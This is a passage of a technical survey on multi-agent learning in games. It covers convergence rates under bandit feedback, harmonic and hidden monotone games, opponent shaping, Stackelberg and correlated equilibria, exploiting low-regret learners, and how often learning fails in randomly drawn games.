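Regularisation also works better than looking ahead under noise. In regularised xy, a small step removes a fraction of about 2ητ from the squared distance to the shifted equilibrium, while noise still adds about 2η²σ². These effects now balance at a squared distance of about ησ²/τ, which smaller steps do reduce. If τ falls like t^(−1/4) and η like t^(−3/4), both the typical distance from the shifted equilibrium and the shift fall like t^(−1/4).

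### When players see only their own payoffs

Often a player learns only the payoff of the action it took, and not what the opponent did or what other actions would have earned. Averages can still reach a gap of order t^(−1/2) in zero-sum matrix games. *The Harder Path* proves that the last iterate cannot match this if the players learn separately. In the game used for the proof, the entries are the probabilities that the row player loses a point to the column player:

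| | Column: A | Column: B |
|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row: B | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The column player's equilibrium strategy is an even split for every small ε, but the row player's depends on ε. The row player should choose A 59% of the time if ε = 0.05 and 43% of the time if ε = −0.05. But once the column player splits evenly, both rows lose exactly half the time, so the row player's payoffs contain no information about ε. If the column player is δ away from an even split, ε changes row A's chance of losing by only 2δε, which takes about 1/(δε)² rounds to detect.

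An averaging method can keep δ large, so 1/ε² rounds are enough. For the last iterate to converge, δ must shrink to about ε, which raises the number of rounds to 1/ε⁴ and gives a rate of t^(−1/4). If only the expected gap has to be small, the column player can make rare large deviations to help the row player learn, which allows a rate of t^(−1/3).

In April 2026, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues showed in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* that mirror descent can reach the t^(−1/4) rate, up to logarithmic factors, with a high-probability guarantee that covers every round. They use the schedules for τ and η described above, also up to logarithmic factors, but replace the usual entropy penalty with −Σ log π(a), which rises steeply as any probability approaches zero. This matters because a player who sees only the payoff of the chosen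 action has to divide it by that action's probability to get an unbiased estimate, and the result can be huge for rare actions. They do not calculate the constants in their proof, but expect them to be large in theory and reasonable in practice.

Seeing the opponent's actions removes the difficulty, because a player can then estimate every entry of the payoff matrix. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives an algorithm whose last iterate converges at the same rate as the averages. The best rates for the gap in zero-sum matrix games are now as follows, ignoring logarithms:

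| What each player sees | Average strategies | Last iterate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact expected payoff of each of its actions | 1/t | 1/t |
| Its own payoff and the opponent's action | t^(−1/2) | t^(−1/2) |
| Its own payoff only | t^(−1/2) | t^(−1/4) |

A player that observes only its own payoffs needs on the order of 10,000 rounds to reach a gap of 0.01 if it can use the average of its iterates, and on the order of 100 million if it must use the last iterate.

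*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtains the t^(−1/4) rate when players choose from any bounded convex set, such as a range of prices. The players observe the exact expected payoff of their chosen strategies instead of one random outcome, so the result is not directly comparable with those for matrix games.

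The rate now extends to two-player zero-sum Markov games, which are harder because the matrix game at each state changes as the players' estimates of future values improve. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Zhang (2026) holds these estimates fixed until the players have visited every state at least once, and limits the size of each update. The gap then falls like t^(−1/4), again ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas the best earlier rate for this problem was slightly worse than t^(−1/9). The theorem assumes that the expected time to travel between any two states is bounded whatever policies the players use. Its bound contains the factor (1 − γ)^(−9/4), which is about 32,000 when γ = 0.99.

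### More than two players

The averaging argument fails with a third player. It requires that a player's payoff against the opponent's average strategy equal its average payoff against the strategies the opponent used. With two opponents, a player's payoff may depend on the combination of their choices. If both opponents show Heads in even rounds and Tails in odd rounds, their choices always match, but if each independently played its average strategy, they would match only half the time. Requiring payoffs to sum to zero does not help, since adding one more player can make any game zero-sum.

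In a general game, low regret ensures only that the record of joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, which can be a very weak guarantee. Legacci and colleagues cite an example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk in which players always have negative regret, even though every action they take is worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

The argument still holds if each player's payoff is a sum of separate two-player games with its neighbours, and all the players' payoffs total zero. Each term then involves only one opponent, so correlations between opponents' choices no longer matter. For Markov games of this type with a fixed number of steps H, *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) combines optimistic updates with an entropy penalty. The last iterate comes within ε of equilibrium after about N²H³/ε updates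 for N players, up to logarithmic factors. Every player must know the full model and see the others' current policies. For infinite-horizon games, *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* proves that a form of fictitious play converges when every interaction involves one central player.

### Harmonic games

In a harmonic game, the gains from switching into and out of each cell of the payoff table balance. These games can have any number of players, and their payoffs need not split into two-player interactions. *No-Regret Learning in Harmonic Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general definition, in which the balance may weight each action differently. This definition includes every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players play all their actions with positive probability.

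They study players who choose the strategy with the highest total past payoff, minus a penalty that keeps the choice from jumping. Exponential weights, the rule behind the earlier result that play in harmonic games keeps returning close to its start, is one example. In continuous time, the same holds for the whole family of rules, from almost every start. For exponential weights in matching pennies, the reason is that the product

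p(1 − p)q(1 − q)

never changes. If the players start at p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, it is 0.04. At the equilibrium it would be 0.0625, so they can never get there. Each player's regret nevertheless stays below a fixed constant, however long they play. In discrete time the players can do worse. With a quadratic penalty in matching pennies, they spiral outwards, as in xy, until they reach the limits of their probabilities and cycle through best responses.

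If the players add a look-ahead step, using either a fresh or a stored payoff, they converge to the set of Nash equilibria from any starting point in every harmonic game, and their regret stays bounded. Monotonicity cannot explain this result, because the equilibria of a harmonic game can form a curved, non-convex set, whereas those of a monotone game always form a convex one. The step size must be small enough for the game, and the players must know the exact expected payoff of each action. The theorem gives no rate of convergence to equilibrium, though the rate is conjectured to be geometric.

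Most games combine harmonic and potential parts, and the look-ahead step does not make play converge in all of them. In Shapley's game, the Jacobian at the equilibrium has eigenvalues −½ ± 0.87i. Near a stationary point, an extragradient step multiplies the component for eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ + η²λ². With η = 0.1, this factor has a magnitude of about 1.05, so in those directions the players move about 5% farther from the equilibrium at each step. The look-ahead step corrects the outward drift caused by taking finite steps round a circle, but in Shapley's game the players would move outwards even in continuous time.

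### Hidden monotone games

These proofs may also fail to apply when neural networks produce the players' strategies, because a zero-sum game can be monotone in those strategies but not in the networks' parameters. Sakos and colleagues call this a hidden monotone structure.

When each player has a single parameter, rescaling the step size makes the strategies' distance from equilibrium a measure of progress again. Let player i's strategy be x_i = χ_i(θ_i), for example a probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ_i)). If g_i is the gradient of the player's cost with respect to its strategy, the gradient with respect to its parameter is χ_i′g_i. Plain gradient play on the parameters therefore moves the strategy at rate −(χ_i′)²g_i, so the strategy hardly moves when χ_i′ is near zero. If each player divides its parameter gradient by (χ_i′)², its strategy moves at rate −g_i, which is plain gradient play in the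 original monotone game.

Sakos and colleagues generalise this to any number of players and parameters, with a matrix in place of the division. If the hidden game is strongly monotone, the last iterate converges geometrically with exact gradients and at rate 1/t with noisy ones. If it is only monotone, the guarantee is for an average of the iterates, at rate 1/√t. The players must be able to calculate how their strategies respond to their parameters, and at every point small parameter changes must be able to produce any small change in strategy. In a test on rock-paper-scissors with a small network for each player, the method found the equilibrium.

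For larger networks, D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses*, replace the matrix with ordinary training. Each round, they calculate the outputs that a gradient step in the hidden game would produce, then train the networks towards those outputs with a standard optimiser such as Adam. For a single learner, the method converges if the fitting error is always less than a fixed fraction α of the intended step, for any α below 1. In a strongly monotone game, their proof requires α to be below μ/L.

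They use the game x²/2 + xy − y²/2, where μ/L is 1/√2, to show that the stricter limit is necessary. If training captures only the part of each step that comes from xy, the error is exactly 1/√2 of the intended step, and the players spiral outwards at every step size. Each round of training still halves the fitting loss, so an engineer watching only that loss would see steady progress.

Without hidden structure, even a slight departure from monotonicity can prevent convergence. The earlier game xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), where extragradient ends on a cycle, violates monotonicity only when y is within about 0.58 of zero, and by at most ε. Some proofs therefore replace monotonicity with one of its useful consequences, the Minty condition, which requires that ξ(z)·(z − z*) ≥ 0 for one particular point z* and every z. Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex–Nonconcave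 Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, point out that this condition forces z* to be a global equilibrium, so it fails in any game that lacks one.

They use a weaker local condition and construct a function for both players to minimise. It is the minimiser's cost plus a large multiple of a score, which is the most the maximiser could gain by moving nearby, minus a penalty for the distance moved. The score is zero exactly when the maximiser's gradient is zero. Gradient descent on this function again has a Lyapunov function, and it finds an ε-approximate stationary point in about 1/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. This does not contradict the exponential lower bound for general min-max problems, because the method needs assumptions that an arbitrary smooth function may not satisfy. The stationary point may also be far from an equilibrium. At a stationary point in one of their examples,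 the maximiser's payoff is 0, although it could get 12.5 by changing its own choice.

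## Methods that use the other players' objectives, the order of moves or a weaker target

Shapley's game has no potential and is not monotone, and look-ahead steps do not lead players to its equilibrium. Methods for such games use the other players' objectives, require one player to move first or learn faster, or aim for something weaker than a Nash equilibrium. An engineer who trains all the players can arrange any of this, but competitors may have reasons to refuse.

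### Cancelling the rotation

Symplectic gradient adjustment replaces the stacked gradient ξ with

ξ + λAᵀξ

where A is the antisymmetric part of the game Jacobian and λ sets the strength of the correction. In a potential game A is zero, so the method is ordinary gradient descent. In the game xy, ξ = (y, −x) and Aᵀξ = (x, y). Subtracting the correction therefore moves the players straight towards the origin, and each step multiplies their squared distance from it by

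(1 − ηλ)² + η²

One hundred steps with η = 0.1 and λ = 1 reduce the distance from 1 to about 0.00005. In this game, an extragradient step is the special case λ = η, and 100 such steps with the same η reduce the distance only to 0.61.

The correction also permits larger steps. Balduzzi and colleagues tested it on a game with costs x²/2 + 10xy and y²/2 − 10xy. The Jacobian's eigenvalues are 1 ± 10i, so gradient play converges only with a step size below about 0.02. At a step size of 0.032, gradient play diverged but the adjusted method converged. With λ = 0.1, for example, the correction changes the eigenvalues to 11 ± 9i and raises the limit to about 0.11.

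In Shapley's game, players who start near the equilibrium converge to it for any fixed λ above 2/3. This does not contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, because the rule is not uncoupled. Each player needs the other's gradient and the cross-derivatives of both costs to calculate its correction.

However, a correction strong enough to do this can also attract players to the wrong point. Suppose the costs are −εx²/2 − xy and −εy²/2 + xy, with ε small and positive. At the origin each player is at the maximum of its own cost. Gradient play moves away from the origin, but the adjusted method converges to it if λ is greater than ε. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore choose the sign of λ at each step by testing whether gradient play is currently shortening or lengthening the gradients. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for suitable parameters, the method avoids strict saddles. Shapley's equilibrium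 is a strict saddle, so a designer has to decide whether such points are worth reaching.

The adjusted step can also go against a player's interest. At x = 1 and y = −0.5 in the game xy, player x would lower its cost by increasing x, but with λ = 1 the adjusted step decreases x. Balduzzi and colleagues accept this because they want training to settle and do not care about the players' losses. This is reasonable for someone training both networks of an image generator, but a firm would have no reason to follow such a rule against a rival.

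### Solving a small game at every step

Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, derive a different correction. A gradient step minimises a linear approximation of the cost plus a penalty on the distance moved. For two players with costs f and g, they add the interaction between the players' moves. The first player chooses its move Δx to minimise

Δx·∇ₓf + Δx·(D_xy f)Δy + ‖Δx‖²/2η

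where D_xy f is the matrix of cross-derivatives, and the second player chooses Δy in the same way using g. Both players then make the moves that form the equilibrium of this small game, which a formula gives directly.

In the game xy, the result is

new x = x − η(new y), new y = y + η(new x)

Each player responds to the move the other is about to make, and each step divides the squared distance from the origin by 1 + η². Extragradient stops converging at η = 1, but this method still halves the squared distance at each step. If the objective is cxy, the divisor is 1 + c²η², so a stronger interaction speeds up convergence. Schäfer and Anandkumar prove a local version of this result for zero-sum games. The more sharply each player's objective curves in that player's own parameters, the smaller the step size has to be.

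The guarantee does not cover general-sum games. For example, when both players minimise xy, they can lower it without limit by moving in opposite directions. With η = 3, competitive gradient descent instead converges to the origin, which is an equilibrium but also a saddle point.

Each player again needs the other's gradient and cross-derivatives, and must expect the other to solve the same small game. Each player can build up the solution by first assuming that the other will not move, then that the other makes the same assumption, and so on.

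### Opponent shaping

In opponent shaping, a learner accounts for its influence on the other player's next update. The best-known method is learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. In the game xy, if y will move to y + ηx, then x minimises x(y + ηx), whose gradient is y + 2ηx. The extra term, 2ηx, damps the motion. With η = 0.1, the distance from the origin shrinks by about 0.5% per step on average, even though y still takes plain gradient steps.

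In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, shaping also changes where the players end up. Suppose a follower cooperates with probability q in every round. A shaper cooperates with probability r if the follower cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, the long-run averages are

shaper: 1 + 4q − rq − rq²

follower: 1 − q + 4rq − rq²

For any fixed q, reciprocating lowers the shaper's payoff, so plain gradient learning reduces r. Once r is below ¼, the follower does best by never cooperating, and both players get a payoff of 1.

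But a larger r also makes the follower learn to cooperate more. A gradient step of size α raises the follower's q by α(4r − 1 − 2rq), and the shaper includes the effect of r on this step in its own gradient. At r = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the shaper gains more from this effect than it loses by reciprocating if α is above about 0.008. According to Garrido-Merchán, shaping produces cooperation because the shaper gets credit for changing what the other player learns.

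The cooperation can be lopsided. A shaper who waits for the follower to finish learning does best with r = ½. The follower then cooperates in every round and earns 1.5, while the shaper earns 4. The outcome can be more equal when both players use LOLA. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that this has produced tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move.

Shaping can also make competition fiercer. In the earlier quantity game, two firms using gradient play each produced 4 units and earned 16. Suppose instead that a firm maximises what its profit will be after its rival's next gradient step, of size ¼. The firms settle at these profits:

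| | Firm 2: plain gradient | Firm 2: shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: plain gradient | 16, 16 | 12.96, 17.28 |
| Firm 1: shaping | 17.28, 12.96 | 13.5, 13.5 |

A shaping firm produces more to get its rival to produce less. Each firm earns more by shaping, whatever its rival does, but both earn less when both shape than when neither does, so the choice of learning method is a prisoner's dilemma. The firms also no longer settle at the original equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues raise this as a general objection to LOLA, which can move a game's stationary points.

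Competitors therefore have a motive to adopt shaping, but not to supply the information it needs. LOLA requires the rival's objective, learning rule and step size, though later methods need less. Model-free opponent shaping treats the rival's whole learning process as one long game and learns from experience how to influence it. Advantage Alignment modifies the advantage, a standard measure of how much better an action is than the policy's average. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes the method as adding the product of the player's own past advantages and the others' current ones. An action that helps the others therefore gains credit if play has gone well for the player so far, and loses credit if it has gone badly. The method works with more than two players, but it still needs estimates of each player's advantages.

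### Moving first

A Stackelberg game has a leader, who commits to a strategy, and a follower, who sees it and gives a best response. If the leader chooses x and the follower's best response is y*(x), the leader climbs the gradient

∂u₁/∂x + (dy*/dx)(∂u₁/∂y)

The second term distinguishes a leader from an ordinary gradient player. LOLA approximates it by modelling one step of the other player's learning, while a Stackelberg method assumes the follower has finished learning.

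In the quantity game, the follower produces half a unit less for every extra unit from the leader. The leader therefore produces 6 and earns 18, while the follower produces 3 and earns 9. Both firms would rather lead, but if both produce the leader's quantity, the price falls to the cost of production and neither earns anything. The method requires the firms to agree on who leads, and neither has a reason to volunteer to follow.

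A leader can also gain by committing to a random choice. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, the payoffs are

| | Follower: A | Follower: B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader: B | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Action A gives the leader 1 more than B, whatever the follower does. If both players move at once, the leader plays A, the follower's best response is A, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to playing B slightly more than half the time, the follower prefers B and the leader gets almost 3.5 on average. This works only if the follower sees the commitment and believes it.

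### Learning at different speeds

When one player learns much faster than the other, it stays close to its best response, so the slower player becomes the leader in effect. Chasnov (2024), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, works out what this does to stability. Suppose each player has one parameter and y learns τ times as fast as x. The Jacobian becomes

[[a, b], [τc, τd]]

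Here a and d are the curvatures of the players' costs in their own parameters, and b and c describe how the players affect each other. A stationary point attracts nearby players if

a + τd > 0 and ad − bc > 0

At a strict local equilibrium, a and d are both positive, so the first condition holds at every speed ratio. The second condition does not contain τ, so changing the speeds cannot make such an equilibrium start or stop attracting. For example, the one-variable LQ game had a = d = 8 and b = c = 8.89, so ad − bc is negative and its equilibrium repels the controllers at every ratio.

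Learning speed does matter at a false solution, where one player is at a maximum of its own cost. Suppose a is negative and d is positive. If ad − bc is positive, the point attracts only when τ is greater than |a|/d, so it stops attracting if x learns fast enough, but making y faster can turn it into an attractor. In the zero-sum game −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/4, where x minimises and y maximises, the origin repels at equal speeds and attracts once y learns more than twice as fast as x. The origin is not a Nash equilibrium, though it is the correct solution if x moves first and y responds. A game can also have one false solution that stops attracting only if x is faster and another that stops only if y is faster, and a single speed ratio may not work for both.

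With more parameters, changing the speeds can rescue a true equilibrium. Let x have the cost x²/2 + xy₁ + 2xy₂, and let the other player choose y₁ and y₂ to minimise

y₁²/4 + 3y₂²/4 − xy₁ + 2xy₂

The origin is an equilibrium, and the Jacobian is

[[1, 1, 2], [−1, 0.5, 0], [2, 0, 1.5]]

Two of its eigenvalues are about −0.05 ± 0.28i, so the players spiral outwards. If the second player learns at least 1.5 times as fast, all the eigenvalues have positive real parts and the origin attracts. Chasnov notes that an equilibrium that attracts at equal speeds can also stop attracting when one player slows down. This cannot happen to a strict equilibrium in a zero-sum game, where unequal speeds can even make convergence faster. In one such game with strong rotation, play converged fastest when one player learned 28 times as fast as the other.

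Choosing the right ratio of learning rates requires knowing both players' costs. Competitors may also disagree about who should learn faster. In experiments by Chasnov and colleagues, the slower learner tended to do better, so each player may prefer to slow down and let the other adapt.

### Correlated equilibria

Another option is to drop the requirement that players choose independently. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a recommended action from a shared random signal, and no player can gain by deviating from their recommendation. A coarse correlated equilibrium only rules out gains from committing to one action in advance.

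In the game of chicken, each player would like to go straight while the other swerves:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The equilibrium in which both players randomise gives them 9.33 in total. They can raise the total to 10.5 by following a signal that tells both to swerve half the time and just one of them, chosen with equal probability, to swerve the rest of the time. A player told to swerve knows that the other will swerve with probability 2/3, so obeying and disobeying both give 4.67 on average. Garrido-Merchán reports that 10.5 is the highest total that any correlated equilibrium of this game can achieve.

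The cycle in Shapley's game also becomes a solution. If a signal picks each of its six cells equally often, neither player gains by disobeying it, and each earns an average of ½ per round, compared with ⅓ at the Nash equilibrium.

Players can reach this weaker target without knowing each other's payoffs, because low regret is enough for coarse correlated equilibria in every finite game. Reaching correlated equilibria requires low swap regret. A player's swap regret is how much it would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played the first.

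The guarantee describes the record of joint play and gives no player a strategy to use on its own. The set of coarse correlated equilibria can also be large, so low regret does not determine what the players will do.

In some games, low regret is still enough to limit the total cost. Suppose that for any two combinations of actions a and a*, the costs satisfy

Σᵢ costᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) ≤ λ cost(a*) + μ cost(a)

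with μ below 1, where a₋ᵢ is what the players other than i do in a. Let a* be the best combination for the group. With low regret, no player does noticeably worse on average than if it had always played its part of a*. Adding this up over the players shows that their average total cost C is at most λ cost(a*) + μC, and so at most λ/(1 − μ) times the best possible. For road traffic with linear travel times, λ = 1 and μ = ¼, which gives the same 4/3 bound as at equilibrium. The drivers' choices never have to settle.

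### Exploiting a low-regret learner

A competitor can run a low-regret algorithm without the other players' cooperation, but an opponent that knows the algorithm can use that knowledge to plan its own moves. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) studies what such an opponent can gain.

In zero-sum games the gain is limited. Suppose a matcher in matching pennies uses exponential weights with step size η, and the mismatcher alternates between Heads and Tails. After each Heads, the matcher is more likely to play Heads, but the mismatcher switches to Tails. The mismatcher wins tanh(η)/2 pennies per round on average, or about 5 pennies every 100 rounds when η = 0.1. Designers normally use a smaller η for longer games, so the gain per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

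In general-sum games it need not shrink. In the following game, the strategist's payoff comes first:

| | Learner: A | Learner: B | Learner: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist: Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Strategist: Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The learner always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. The strategist plays Up for the first 500 rounds, during which the learner chooses A and A builds up a lead of 50. The strategist then switches to Down. The learner takes about 50 rounds to abandon A, then plays C for the remaining 450 because B is still recovering from its early losses. The strategist earns about 900 in total. If it had committed to any fixed mixture of Up and Down and the learner had best-responded, it could have earned at most 0.

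The learner also earns about 0, and no fixed action would have earned it more, so its regret is about 0. But it would have earned 450 more by playing B each time it played C. Low swap regret prevents this kind of exploitation. Assos and colleagues cite proofs that, against a learner with low swap regret, a strategist cannot keep earning noticeably more per round than a Stackelberg leader would, and that only such learners have this protection.

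The strategist needs to know the learner's payoffs and algorithm, and even then planning can be difficult. Assos and colleagues prove that finding the exact best plan against a learner that best-responds to past play is NP-hard in general. This hardness gives the learner little protection in practice, because good plans are easy to find in some games. In some repeated auctions, for example, a seller can extract almost all the value from a buyer that uses a standard low-regret algorithm.

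### Risk-averse and noisy players

Changing the players' preferences can also make a game tractable. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, study players who dislike the uncertainty that others create and who do not optimise perfectly. In a two-player game, player i chooses its probabilities πᵢ to minimise

max over p of [−πᵢᵀRᵢp − Dᵢ(p, π₋ᵢ)] + εᵢνᵢ(πᵢ)

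Here Rᵢ is the player's payoff matrix and π₋ᵢ is the opponent's strategy. The player prepares for the opponent to use a less favourable strategy p, but the penalty Dᵢ limits how far p can be from π₋ᵢ. The last term keeps the player's choices partly random. A solution for all the players is a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium.

To see why this helps, treat the choice of each p as the move of an imaginary adversary. Each player and its adversary have exactly opposed interests in the payoff πᵢᵀRᵢp, so the payoffs cancel in the symmetric part of the Jacobian, as they do in a zero-sum game. Whether the enlarged game is monotone then depends only on the penalties and the noise. For example, let Dᵢ = ‖p − π₋ᵢ‖²/2tᵢ and νᵢ = ‖πᵢ‖²/2, where a larger tᵢ means more aversion to risk. The game is monotone for every possible pair of payoff matrices if

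ε₁t₂ ≥ ¼ and ε₂t₁ ≥ ¼

Noise and risk aversion can together allow standard low-regret methods to find the equilibrium. The more risk-averse one player is, the less noise the other needs. Mazumdar and colleagues extended the result to any number of players and to Markov games with a finite horizon. They also found that parameters in the tractable range could reproduce people's average behaviour in 13 laboratory games to within 1%.

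The new equilibrium is unique if the inequalities above are strict, but it can be a poor one. Suppose two players each earn 1 for choosing the same side of a coin. By symmetry, a unique equilibrium must have both players choose Heads or Tails with equal probability. They then earn ½ each on average, although they could earn 1 each by agreeing on Heads. Large payoffs are also a problem, because multiplying them all by 100 leaves the condition unchanged but makes the penalty on p matter much less. Each player then plans for something close to the worst case.

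A player needs only its own payoffs and the opponent's current strategy to learn in this way. But a competitor who is not risk-averse could usually earn more by deviating, so the equilibrium is stable only if the players have these preferences or an engineer builds them in.

*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) extends the idea to two-player Markov games with no final step. With enough noise and risk aversion, a small change in the payoffs causes only a small change in the equilibrium strategies, which prevents the sudden jumps that made value iteration fail in such games. Value iteration then contracts, and a version of Q-learning, which learns the Q-values from experience, converges. The proof requires a discount factor below a limit that depends on how strongly monotone the modified game is, so it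 requires more noise or risk aversion when players care more about the future.

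## How often learning fails in randomly drawn games

Counterexamples and hardness theorems show that learning can fail, but not how often it does. To estimate this, researchers draw many games at random and count the failures.

### Linear-quadratic games

The two LQ games in which policy gradient ended in a limit cycle came from a random search. Mazumdar and colleagues considered games with two controllers and a two-dimensional state. For each setting of the other parameters, they drew 1,000 random matrices A, which determine how the state moves without control, and counted the games with an equilibrium that policy gradient almost surely avoids. The share ranged from 0 to about 25%, peaking when r, one of the cost parameters, was near 0.35.

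With 1,000 draws, chance can shift a share of 25% by only about 3 percentage points either way, so the range from 0 to 25% comes mainly from the choice of parameters. The earlier game with one state variable shows how much this choice can matter. Its state moved to 2.5z + u₁ + u₂, and its symmetric equilibrium repelled the controllers. If we replace 2.5 with a number a and keep the same costs, that equilibrium repels them when a is above 1.93 and attracts them when a is below it. If we draw a uniformly between 0 and 1, the equilibrium never repels them. It repels them in 3% of draws between 0 and 2, and in 52% of draws between 0 and 4.

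Learning does not always fail when an equilibrium is repelling. In the one-variable game, controllers that leave the symmetric equilibrium settle at another one. Learning may also fail in some of the games that Mazumdar and colleagues did not count, because an attracting equilibrium guarantees convergence only from nearby starting policies.

### Memory and payoff correlation

*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2013) studies experience-weighted attraction, a learning rule that economists have fitted to people's behaviour in experiments, in games with a payoff table. Each player keeps a score for every action. At each step, the player multiplies the old scores by 1 − α and adds what each action would earn on average against the opponent's current strategy. The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × score). A larger α shortens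 the player's memory, and a larger β strengthens the preference for actions with high scores.

If α is zero, this is the exponential weights method. If α is positive, the scores can settle only when each equals its action's payoff divided by α. The strategies then form a quantal response equilibrium with τ = α/β. Forgetting therefore damps the motion, like the regularisation described earlier.

Galla and Farmer simulated two-player games with 50 actions per player. They drew the payoffs from a normal distribution and varied the correlation Γ between the players' payoffs. A game with Γ = −1 is zero-sum, and Γ = 0 means the payoffs are unrelated. Players with short memories and nearly opposed payoffs converged to a single fixed point. With long memories and less strongly opposed payoffs, their strategies followed limit cycles or became chaotic. With long memories and positively correlated payoffs,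 the games had a huge number of stable fixed points.

In the chaotic games, an action's probability could fall as low as 10⁻⁷² and later surge again. A player who noticed a simple cycle could predict the opponent's next move and exploit it. Galla and Farmer argue that players can't do this when the chaos is high-dimensional, because they would need an unrealistic amount of data.

Convergence becomes rarer as the number of players grows. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated the boundary between stable and unstable learning for games with very many actions. If the payoffs are uncorrelated, p players converge to a unique fixed point only if α/β, after rescaling β for the size of the game, exceeds

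√(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718. This is a demanding condition, because players who forget that quickly hardly distinguish good actions from bad ones. At the boundary in a two-player game, an action whose payoff is one standard deviation above average is only 2.7 times as likely as an average one. With ten players, it is only 1.4 times as likely.

Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because any amount of forgetting makes learning stable if the players adjust slowly. With three or more players, learning can be chaotic over a range of memory lengths even if the payoffs sum to zero.

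Most of the evidence for games with many players comes from this calculation, because simulating ten players with ten actions each would require 100 billion random payoffs. Sanders and colleagues simulated at most five players, with only four actions each, and the calculation was less accurate there than in larger two-player games. They classified a run as chaotic if it had not settled or begun to repeat within 500,000 steps. Some runs look chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settle, so a shorter limit would have overstated how often learning fails.

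### Best-reply cycles

A simpler test needs only the payoff table. Suppose two players take turns, each choosing the best reply to the other's last action. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Column: A | Column: B | Column: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 4, 1 | 1, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Row: B | 2, 6 | 5, 2 | 1, 5 |
| Row: C | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 4, 3 |

From (A, A), the column player switches to B to get 5 instead of 1. The row player then switches to B, the column player returns to A, and the row player returns to A, after which they repeat these four moves forever. But (C, C) is an equilibrium, and players who reach it stay there. From (A, C), they reach it if the row player moves first, but enter the cycle if the column player does.

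Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, use the relative size of the cycles to predict how often learning will fail. If each player has C actions that belong to cycles, and the game has n₁ equilibria in fixed choices, the predicted failure rate is

C/(C + n₁)

In the example, C is 2 and n₁ is 1, so the prediction is 2/3.

They tested this on 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player, starting each learning rule from 100 different points in every game. The six rules were fictitious play, the replicator dynamic, a form of reinforcement learning, and three versions of experience-weighted attraction, including one in which players anticipate each other's next move. The researchers grouped the games by the number and length of their cycles and compared each group's predicted and actual failure rates. The weighted R², the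 share of the variation that the prediction explains, was above 0.75 for all six rules.

The prediction is much less reliable for a single game. On average, the rules converged together only about 60% of the time, so no single number could predict the outcome for every rule. Learning failed to converge in some games without cycles. It also converged in some games with no equilibrium in fixed choices, because rules such as fictitious play can reach an equilibrium in which players randomise.

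Near-ties between payoffs cause many of the errors. In the table above, if the row player chooses B, the column player gets 6 from A and 5 from C. A column player that does not always pick the best action may try C. The row player then prefers C too, and they reach the equilibrium. When Pangallo and colleagues replaced every best-reply payoff with 1 and every other payoff with 0, the prediction became almost perfect for every rule except fictitious play.

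When learners fail to converge, their strategies tend to move chaotically rather than follow the best-reply cycle. Pangallo and colleagues suggest that these cycles indicate a more complicated payoff structure, which makes an equilibrium harder to reach.

### How common the cycles are

*A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2017) classifies games with two actions per player by the order of their payoffs. Two of the 16 possible orderings produce a best-reply cycle, as in matching pennies, so one game in eight has a cycle if all payoffs are independent. Players in games with a cycle fail to converge if they respond quickly enough to changes in payoffs.

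Cycles become more common as the number of actions grows. With 30 actions per player and uncorrelated payoffs, Pangallo and colleagues calculate that 84% of games have at least one cycle and 36% have no equilibrium in fixed choices. The average predicted failure rate is 70%. Cycles are even more common when the players' payoffs are negatively correlated. With ten actions per player and a correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games have no cycle.

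This seems to contradict the result that two-player zero-sum games are stable with any amount of forgetting. The likely explanation is that the players in the two studies learn at different speeds. After adjusting for the size of the game, the players in Pangallo and colleagues' study respond about 20 times as strongly to each payoff as those in Sanders and colleagues' simulations. The stability result assumes small steps, and larger steps can overshoot the equilibrium, as they do in the game xy.

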